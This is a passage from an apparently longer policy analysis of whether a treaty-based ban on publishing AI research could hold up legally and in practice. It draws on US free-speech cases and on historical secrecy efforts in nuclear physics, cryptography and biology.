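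While The Progressive's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no higher court decided whether the government may treat privately produced information as born secret.

A government that believed AI might cause human extinction could use Warren's argument, since the harm would be irreparable and a single paper might bring it closer. The government would find it much harder to show that the harm was direct and immediate. In 1979, everybody accepted that hydrogen bombs existed and knew what they could do. A paper on training efficiency would lead to disaster only if other people used it to build a much more powerful system and then lost control of it, possibly decades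 later. Experts would testify on both sides about whether this could happen at all. A law that named the restricted subjects precisely would help, as one did in the Wisconsin case, but the government would probably still fail the test for most individual papers.

The case also shows that an injunction does little once someone else publishes. Hansen needed only one newspaper to print his material. During a thirty-year halt, the government would have to win every such case before publication, including those where the author lived abroad.

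### Is a training program speech?

Much machine learning knowledge is in code, and courts have treated code differently from articles. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption method as an academic paper and as source code. American export rules then treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed a licence. He sued, and a federal district court ruled that source code is speech.

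In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and offered no adequate court review. The ruling protected source code, which programmers read and write, but not object code, the translated version that a computer runs. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. As Mark and Scher point out, Bernstein's victory therefore binds no court today.

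Later judges have considered what code does as well as what it communicates. In 2001 another federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the program did something that Congress could regulate. A government could make a similar argument for restricting a finished program that trains models on scattered computers. It would have much more trouble suppressing a paper that explained the method, and a competent programmer could turn that paper into a program.

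Model weights are further from speech than either, because a human reader can learn almost nothing from a list of billions of numbers. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. That would make it easier to control the spread of finished models, but not the spread of better methods.

### Designs that might survive

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about approval systems, in which a developer must satisfy a regulator before training or releasing a model. They compare these to the approval of new aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. If a court decided that releasing a model was a form of speech, it would treat the requirement as an "administrative" prior restraint, which is easier to defend because fair procedures can protect the applicant. Under the standard set by a 1965 case on film censorship, officials must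 decide quickly, and a court must be able to review a refusal promptly.

By that standard, some features of the treaty drafts look weak. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would give the international agency thirty days to consider a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but would let it extend that period any number of times. An applicant could appeal only to the agency's own head or council. A similar system would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if Congress set a fixed deadline and let applicants go to an American court.

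A shifting boundary also causes legal problems. American criminal laws must be clear about what they forbid, and a ban on "significantly" more capable AI would need much more detail to meet that standard. Mark and Scher expect Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could act, and that normal rule-making might be too slow for AI. Congress also could not simply let an international body set the boundary. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, as enforceable American law. An American regulator would probably have to adopt a foreign Director-General's emergency change before it could be enforced in the United States.

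Congress has more freedom when it regulates what people do or own. Limits on chips and training runs raise few free-speech problems, as do most provisions of the Sanders and Casar bill. The government is also not obliged to fund research it considers dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin with the funding and publication of research. In the United States, funding is close to the easiest place to start, and publication is close to the hardest. However, private companies pay for most of the relevant research, so withdrawing public grants would have a limited effect.

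Employment may give the government more control over publication. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit writings for review before publication. If the government hired leading AI researchers under similar agreements, or required such agreements for access to secret work, it could control much of what those researchers later published without proving that each paper was dangerous. The agreements would not bind researchers who declined the job or the access.

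Two existing laws already restrict technical information, though each leaves a large gap:

- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government put a secrecy order on a patent application that might harm national security. The inventor may then be unable to disclose, publish or even use the invention, and can go to prison for breaking the order. Officials renew the orders yearly, and more than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. According to Scher and colleagues, hundreds of orders over the decades have concerned cryptography. But the system depends on people applying for patents, and machine learning researchers can avoid it by not applying.
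- "Deemed export" rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which can require a licence. They could stop an American company from showing a restricted method to some of its own foreign staff. But the rules exempt published information and basic research intended for publication. They also do nothing to stop Americans from sharing methods with one another.

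Congress could close these gaps by extending secrecy orders to unpatented algorithms and removing the exemption for basic research. Either step would make the law more useful for a halt, but it would also bring the law closer to the classic prior restraint that courts tend to strike down.

### China and the European Union

The Chinese constitution protects scientific research, but Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating it. The government can classify scientific work as a state secret, and since 2020 it has restricted exports of several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation systems. It could probably impose something like Article VIII by administrative order. Other countries would find it hard to tell whether it had done so, because the government could use the same control over researchers to employ them in secret.

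The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and scientific research, but allows limits that are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. European judges would therefore weigh the danger against the restriction, without the strong American presumption against prior restraint. Governments would still have to change two sets of EU rules to carry out Article VIII. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and the EU's export controls exempt basic research and information already in the public domain.

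### The objection from free inquiry

Even a ban that survived in court might be wrong. Defenders of free inquiry argue that nobody can predict what a line of research will be good for, and that science corrects its mistakes because outsiders can read and criticise it. Restricted research loses much of that criticism. Officials would also have an incentive to restrict too much, since they would take the blame for a disaster but not for a discovery that never happened.

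Scher and colleagues regard a ban as regrettable but necessary, and hope it can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" even if it is somewhat broad within AI. In response to the fear that such controls would help authoritarian governments, they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because they expect superintelligence to leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They consider the risks of a treaty smaller, and suggest limiting them through narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency.

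This answer depends on a forecast about superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is likely within a decade, and likely to be fatal, can reasonably accept losing a good deal of research to prevent it, while someone who thinks it is remote will see only the losses. The hope that the ban would be narrow is also hard to reconcile with the commentary on Article VIII, which describes a broad one. The ban would stop work it isn't aimed at, such as a new optimiser for medical scans, and patients would be among those harmed.

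Secrecy could also make the halt harder to end. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a strong alignment field with years of success behind it and an established consensus that its methods work. Researchers build such a consensus by publishing results and letting others try to find flaws in them. If the most informative results were restricted because they also made training cheaper, only a small group of vetted researchers could check them, and governments would have to rely largely on that group's word when deciding whether to restart AI development.

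## Did nuclear secrecy keep knowledge from spreading?

The American system of nuclear secrecy has restricted a whole field of knowledge for about eighty years, far longer than most halt proposals would need. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so something slowed their spread, but it is hard to say how much secrecy contributed.

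The main history of nuclear secrecy is Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), which he wrote without a security clearance. Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that the people who built the secrecy system thought it would be temporary. Even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the Second World War.

### The physicists' agreement

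Nuclear secrecy began with scientists, not governments. In 1935 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the idea. They thought the nuclear chain reaction Szilard feared was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes what happened when a workable mechanism appeared.

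In January 1939 news of fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it, reached New York. If each fission released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In March Fermi went along with the majority of a small group of colleagues and asked the journal Physical Review to hold back Columbia's papers. Szilard's friends then won support from prominent British physicists and other American laboratories. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts.

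Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep an agreement that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A misleading press release had also made it look as if the Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April 1939 his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes. A machine learning laboratory that doubted its rivals' promises and needed to impress investors would have much the same reasons to publish.

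The second attempt at secrecy went better because the war had begun. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors. Fermi reluctantly kept back a measurement showing that carbon would suit a reactor, and Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that reactors would produce the element later named plutonium. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

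In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), the government's history of the bomb project, Smyth calls the voluntary arrangement very successful. But he adds that war work soon absorbed so many physicists that almost no papers reached the committee. Much of the drop in publication therefore came from giving physicists other work.

In June 1940, despite the secrecy, Physical Review printed one important Berkeley paper on the first step towards plutonium, because its authors hadn't noticed any connection with fission. The reviewers envisaged in Article VIII would have the same difficulty catching a sensitive result if the researcher didn't realise it was sensitive.

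Weart thinks the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Katja Grace's more cautious study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

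In the Soviet Union, the lack of published research was itself a clue to secret work abroad. Georgii Flerov, a physicist serving in the air force, looked for new foreign papers on uranium and found that they had stopped appearing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that other countries were building an atomic bomb and wrote to scientists and officials, including Stalin. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

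Flerov could draw his conclusion because the silence was sudden and nobody had explained it. A publicly announced halt would give foreign scientists less to infer from missing papers. But the list of banned topics would show them where experts thought progress was possible, and a government could hardly keep that list secret while punishing people for violating it.

### How nuclear information became born secret

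The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, enforced strict compartmentalisation, so people learned only what they needed for their own work. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the government published Smyth's history, which gave the public a general account of the project. It also limited what others could discuss, since Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties.

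Some of the Manhattan Project's leaders doubted that secrecy could last. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, wrote to President Truman in September 1945 that the secret lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing processes. He also argued that the country could not keep scientific findings from the Soviet Union without keeping them from most American scientists too. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted to focus on controlling nuclear materials rather than documents.

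Congress chose to control both. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, Wilson (2021) writes that Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while a committee was working on the law. Without that leak, the special legal category for nuclear secrets might never have existed.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 used the term "restricted data" for information about making nuclear weapons, using nuclear material for power, and producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. All of it was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided otherwise, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Wellerstein said in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that about three people probably drafted and proofread the clause (D'Agostino, 2021). In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could build and run reactors.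 The new version kept the restricted data rule but let companies see some of the information under permits and allowed more sharing with allies.

The system depended on separating dangerous knowledge about weapons from safe knowledge about peaceful uses, and Wilson notes that this boundary proved unstable. The United States itself spread the supposedly safe knowledge. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne, a US national laboratory, and that at least one of them went on to lead South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. South Africa later built nuclear weapons. Carrigan finds that almost every successful weapons programme sent scientists abroad early on, often for training in civilian nuclear energy. Article VIII has a similar weakness, because someone who learns to train large models for drug discovery could use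 much of that skill on general-purpose AI.

Officials also applied the rules unevenly. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same classification guide in which two reviewers had blacked out different passages, and he could sometimes recover the full text by comparing them. The missing details were usually dull, such as the size of a nozzle. Wellerstein also says that people inside the system are poor at telling real secrets from information already on Wikipedia. But each decision to withhold information makes sense to the official who makes it, because publishing usually brings only a small benefit and nobody can undo it.

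### What Soviet spies obtained

Compartmentalisation did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from passing documents to the Soviet Union. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and they tested their own in August 1949.

Soviet leaders had good information from the spies years before they could make much use of it. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, saw British secrets in 1942, but he had very little uranium, and progress was slow until Hiroshima. Stalin then ordered a crash programme. The government obtained uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and used prisoners to mine it in Central Asia. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, hundreds of thousands of people, including builders, worked at the programme's sites in the late 1940s. The bomb took four years from Stalin's order, about as long as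 the Manhattan Project, which had no existing plans to copy.

The stolen documents did not remove the need for experiments. Kurchatov could not show the early British reports to his colleagues, and the head of the secret police suspected that they were disinformation. Even after receiving Fuchs's description, Soviet physicists had to check everything for themselves. In Wellerstein's view, they used the material as a goal and as a check on their own results. That probably saved some time by showing which routes were worth following. Smyth's public report also helped them choose between routes.

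How much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program depends partly on how good Soviet physicists already were. A RAND team that studied their papers from 1939 and 1940 judged the physicists to be as advanced as anyone, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. The New York Review of Books describes Soviet nuclear physics in that period as not very strong, and held back by delays in hearing of Western discoveries. Russian scientists and former intelligence officers were still arguing in the 1990s about who deserved credit for the bomb.

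The hydrogen bomb better shows how much a well-kept secret can delay a rival, because the spies missed the main idea. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that Fuchs had passed on early American designs that did not work, and that Soviet scientists spent years trying to develop them. American physicists found the idea behind a workable design in the spring of 1951, and Soviet physicists arrived at an equivalent in early 1954. Secrecy therefore protected one of the most valuable ideas in weapons physics for about three years against a rival with excellent scientists and almost unlimited state support. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had tested a less powerful hydrogen bomb of its own design.

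A weaker rival would have taken longer. Howard Morland, who had little physics training, worked out the same idea for his 1979 article in The Progressive, 28 years after its discovery. During a halt, most violators would be somewhere between Morland and the Soviet state in capability. They might be skilled, but they would have little money and have to hide their work.

### The Nth Country Experiment

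In the spring of 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began to test whether a small country could design a bomb without access to secret information. It asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" from public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. None of the three had worked on weapons before.

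The physicists could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations, but they had to avoid classified documents. An informal committee supervised the project and communicated with them only in writing, so that its members' reactions wouldn't give anything away. The organisers expected the work to take a year, but it took about three, partly because the physicists worked part-time. It ended with a hypothetical test in April 1967. An experienced weapons designer then told them that their bomb would have worked, with an explosive force of the same order as that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

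The result is strong evidence against relying on secrecy about design. But Livermore had not picked ordinary graduates, and the same weapons designer doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The three also had good computers and knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They didn't have to build anything, so the experiment could not measure the practical skill needed to manufacture a bomb.

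It also left out fissile material. A supporting estimate was that a typical plutonium plant would cost $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run, and need a staff of several hundred. Plutonium was the main expense of the imagined programme. A country could therefore have had its design within a few years and still been a long way from having a bomb.

The experiment also shows how odd the born secret rule is. The physicists used only public sources, yet any weapons design they produced would be born secret, so Livermore had to give them security clearances. In the versions of the report available in 2025, the Department of Energy still withheld the list of publications they had read. Under a comparable rule for machine learning, a student who found a better training method at home would have to treat it as a state secret, and might not know that it was one.

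### Centrifuges and A. Q. Khan

Knowledge of how to produce fissile material seems more promising to protect than knowledge of bomb design. From the late 1950s the main concern was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium used in bombs from the more common kind. Centrifuge plants need much less electricity than the huge plants of the Manhattan Project and are easier to hide. The centrifuge resembles a more efficient training algorithm in that both reduce the industrial effort needed to make something dangerous.

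In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research. But by then Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, had already repeated that work in America, and his 1960 report on it remained available. Carrigan notes that the report later helped Iraqi scientists with their own centrifuges.

Commercial interest weakened the secrecy further. Companies wanted centrifuges to make fuel for power stations, and in the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed a joint enterprise, URENCO, to build them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors. In 1975, about fifteen years after the 1960 classification, he left for Pakistan with copied designs and the names of suppliers. He led the enrichment programme that produced uranium for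 Pakistan's bombs, and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan's customers did not all benefit equally. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete system Khan apparently promised. Iran had more engineers, but many of its early centrifuges destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually discovered that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. Carrigan estimates that they lost weeks of work to this problem. Skilled engineers could work out a missing piece of tacit knowledge fairly quickly, but the equipment was of little use without them.

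Dennis also cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb.

### Did secrecy buy years?

Wellerstein sets out the best argument for secrecy, which is that it may make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, even if it cannot prevent a country from building one. Diplomats can use the extra time. He does not find this argument crazy but says evidence for it is hard to establish. When a government gives up because of a delay, the delay leaves no record.

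Wellerstein leans towards thinking that other barriers mattered more than secrecy. Countries that tried to build nuclear weapons rarely succeeded or failed because of information that someone could write down. Politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage explain the outcomes better, and Wellerstein thinks secrets are probably worth much less than the American secrecy system implies. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier, although it supports protecting design information.

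Dennis takes a middle position, arguing that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme but makes early failures more common and the whole effort slower and more expensive. In 1952 the United States founded the Livermore laboratory and gave its designers full access to Los Alamos's secrets, yet their first two tests failed, partly because they had tried unfamiliar designs. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but they had to work out much of the technology again after the 1946 Act cut them off from American help. Restrictions on collaboration probably contributed more to such delays than the secrecy of documents did.

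Together, the cases suggest that secrecy delayed opponents by a few years at a time, and by longer if they had little money or training. The Soviet bomb is the hardest case to reconcile with a larger effect. Stalin's scientists had the most important secrets by 1945 but still needed four years to build an industry. If they had lacked those secrets but had plenty of uranium, they might have finished at about the same time, although this can't be tested.

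Secrecy and control of materials also reinforced each other. A government that has to work out for itself how to make fissile material may need larger plants and more foreign purchases, which give inspectors and spies more to find. Khan's theft was so damaging because it gave Pakistan the means to make fissile material. That is a reason to protect production methods more closely than designs, which three young physicists could largely work out from what they found in a library.

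### What carries over to machine learning

Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) pointed out that governments developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies do most AI research. The contrast is real, but fission research began openly in universities. By late April 1939, physicists had published the facts that made a chain reaction seem possible. They withheld later discoveries that made a bomb practical, and the government soon employed most of the people who could have made more such discoveries.

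Far more is already public in machine learning than was in nuclear physics, so governments could protect only unpublished company methods and new discoveries. They would have to impose secrecy on companies with customers and investors. A halt would also leave many researchers without work like the wartime projects that kept physicists too busy to write papers.

The physicists also expected to withhold their work only briefly. Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Szilard proposed paying young physicists who held back work, because they had not yet built reputations. A halt agreement could copy both ideas. A dated, sealed record would protect a researcher's claim to a discovery, but after thirty years many of the researchers would have retired, and the credit would come too late to help anyone's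 career much.

Written information is also more useful in machine learning than in nuclear weapons work. Wellerstein contrasts plutonium chemistry, in which a novice with good instructions might die, with a computer virus, whose code is the finished weapon. A training program is closer to the virus. If Fuchs had stolen a training program, Soviet scientists with enough chips could have run it the same day, without first building an industry to supply uranium. They would still have wanted to check it, but they could have done so by running it.

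Controls on materials worked better than the other nuclear controls, but they would be harder to repeat with chips. The 1946 Act made the American government the sole owner of fissile material in the country, when hardly any existed elsewhere. Companies have already sold AI chips around the world, and the draft treaty would let anyone keep the equivalent of sixteen H100s. Chip production depends on a few companies, however, so governments could control new chips more easily than those already sold.

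A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, which a cleverer design can reduce somewhat but cannot keep cutting by a factor of three every year. On most estimates, the compute needed for a given AI capability has been falling at least that fast, a difference that no amount of enforcement would remove. Governments could therefore let the basic design of the atomic bomb become public and still rely on controlling uranium and plutonium. They could rely on controlling chips in the same way only while dangerous models needed more chips than people were allowed to own.

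## What happened when publication was restricted in open academic fields?

Nuclear physicists worked openly on fission for little more than a year before war and government secrecy closed the field. Cryptography and biology are closer comparisons for machine learning, because researchers in both continued to publish while officials or colleagues tried to hold some results back.

### The dispute over cryptography

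Cryptography is the science of protecting messages with codes. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, had a near-monopoly on the subject in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. They had used no classified material, but according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA had regarded the technique as classified.

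Mathematicians working for the British government had found much the same methods a few years earlier. Their employer kept the work secret for more than twenty years, until 1997, but outsiders needed only a few years to rediscover the ideas.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. The Institute went ahead with an October meeting where Hellman's group was due to speak. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman's two students not to present their papers, because the university could more easily defend a professor in court, so they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them.

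*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that Justice Department lawyers concluded in May 1978 that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on private cryptographic research. The legal threat was therefore weak, but the rules could still intimidate people. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from an optics meeting, according to *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment.

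The government had stronger legal authority when inventors applied for patents. In 1978 the Patent Office used the Invention Secrecy Act against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and against three Seattle engineers who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. According to Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), Davida's order threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, but gave no justification, end date or route of appeal. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted his order in about two months and the scrambler order that October.

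NSA staff had disagreed about whether to keep the scrambler secret. A declassified passage in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) shows that one senior official thought it was "too late to try to close the door", because so many similar systems were already public. The agency's operations directorate wanted secrecy anyway.

The NSA also reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research. It approved a grant that Ron Rivest of MIT then used to help develop RSA, the first practical public-key system of its kind. According to the internal history, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Officials under Article VIII would face the same problem when deciding which machine learning projects to allow.

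### What voluntary review caught

Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, first wanted a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over academic work.

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up a nine-member study group. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA could suggest changes or delays, and an author who disagreed could ask a five-person committee to review the paper. Nobody had to take part or follow the advice. Davida, the only dissenter, argued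 that reviewers would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found national security problems in two. In both cases it reached an agreement that satisfied everyone. But the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get past it, and the biggest ones, Diffie and Hellman's paper and the description of RSA, had come out before the review system existed. The small number of problem papers therefore does not show that review protected much.

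Wallerstein also doubted that the system would work elsewhere. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as they did. A single large machine learning conference now accepts thousands of papers. If reviewers flagged two in every 46, a conference with 5,000 papers would give them more than 200 difficult cases.

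Accounts differ on how many researchers cooperated. Pierce quotes a judgement from the early 1980s that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that many cryptographers and universities did submit papers, and that the NSA said it approved about 93% of them.

Markoff's article concerned a paper that the NSA had apparently not approved. Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood on the stage in 1977, had written the paper at Xerox about fast, cheap encryption. Xerox executives said that the NSA had asked the company not to publish it, while the NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. A colleague passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites over a computer network. Gilmore had never agreed to the review system and broke no criminal law.

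Inman recalled that the system lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. But according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), it was still in effect in the mid-1990s, had led to few requests for changes, and seemed to have done no lasting harm to academic research. Both accounts could be accurate if the procedure formally remained in effect after most researchers had lost interest. The study group had designed the procedure when governments were still the main users of cryptography, but by the 1990s online commerce needed cryptography too.

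### Why export limits lasted longer

Diffie and Landau (2002), in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, call the attempt to control research a "dramatic failure" but judge that export controls kept strong encryption from spreading widely for about forty years.

The controls worked on products, and they affected American customers as well as foreign ones. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a strong version for the home market and a weak one for export was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption, or none, to everyone.

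A 1992 agreement gave fast export approval to some encryption products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work to break as a 40-bit key.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department, and in 1998 it loosened the limits on 56-bit products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 2000 it dropped key length as a major test for export. Online commerce had made encryption necessary, and foreign companies were ready to supply it. Open-source programs, whose code anyone can change, could be exported without encryption, which foreign programmers could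 then add. The American military also wanted to buy commercial software with good security, and officials feared that Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit would lead the Supreme Court to strike down the rules.

Inman later said that strong encryption had spread more slowly than the NSA expected because few people outside governments wanted it. The forty years of success therefore depended partly on low demand. By contrast, large companies would already be selling AI when a halt began, and they would be eager to improve it.

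Controlling encryption exports was also easier than enforcing a halt on AI development would be. An encryption method protects no messages until somebody builds it into a product and people use it, so officials could tolerate the papers and restrict the products. But a better training method can be dangerous even with a single user, if that user has enough chips.

### Biologists who agreed to wait

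In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and to keep deferring the most hazardous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested the early fears had been too great.

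Researchers seem to have respected the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. They had proposed it themselves, it covered particular experiments and left them free to publish, and hardly any companies depended on the work. But an agreement among scientists who publish could not restrain a government working in secret, and in the same years the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

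The next major dispute was about results that already existed. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them for public health.

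Officials did not produce a workable system in time. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to about a year. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board examined revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

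The attempt at redaction came very late, after the experiments were finished and reviewers and colleagues already knew the results. It also failed because there was no safe way to share the redacted parts. A halt would need one from the start, because alignment researchers would sometimes have to see results too sensitive to publish.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government tried to act earlier in the process by stopping new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily, but let some projects continue for public health reasons. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review of such proposals before funding them.

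This held for three years because the laboratories depended on federal grants, which the government could withhold without censoring anyone. The government had much less influence over laboratories that were abroad or privately funded, and most machine learning research is privately funded.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and life uses mainly one form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Scientists fear that immune systems and natural predators might not recognise mirror bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had earlier hoped to build a mirror cell themselves, warned of the danger and argued that nobody should create such organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe. The international scientific community has since taken up the warning, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte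 à la biologie miroir*.

Mirror life was still hypothetical in November 2026, when *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on research into detecting it. Some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict mirror life research, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea.

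Even so, preventing mirror life is proving difficult, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Mirror molecules might lead to better medicines, but scientists who make larger and more complicated ones also learn some of what they need to build a mirror organism. They have to decide where useful chemistry should stop, much as a treaty body would have to decide which medical AI research was too general.

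The agreement has lasted two years, but nothing has tested it yet, because nobody can build a mirror organism and no company has a product that depends on one. Still, the agreement shows that experts will sometimes reject a goal of their own field before anyone reaches it. Machine learning researchers are much further from such a consensus, and many of them earn their living from work a halt would forbid.

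### How much secrecy slows later work

These disputes show whether restrictions lasted, but not how much they slowed research. Two economic studies of the world wars come closer to measuring that.

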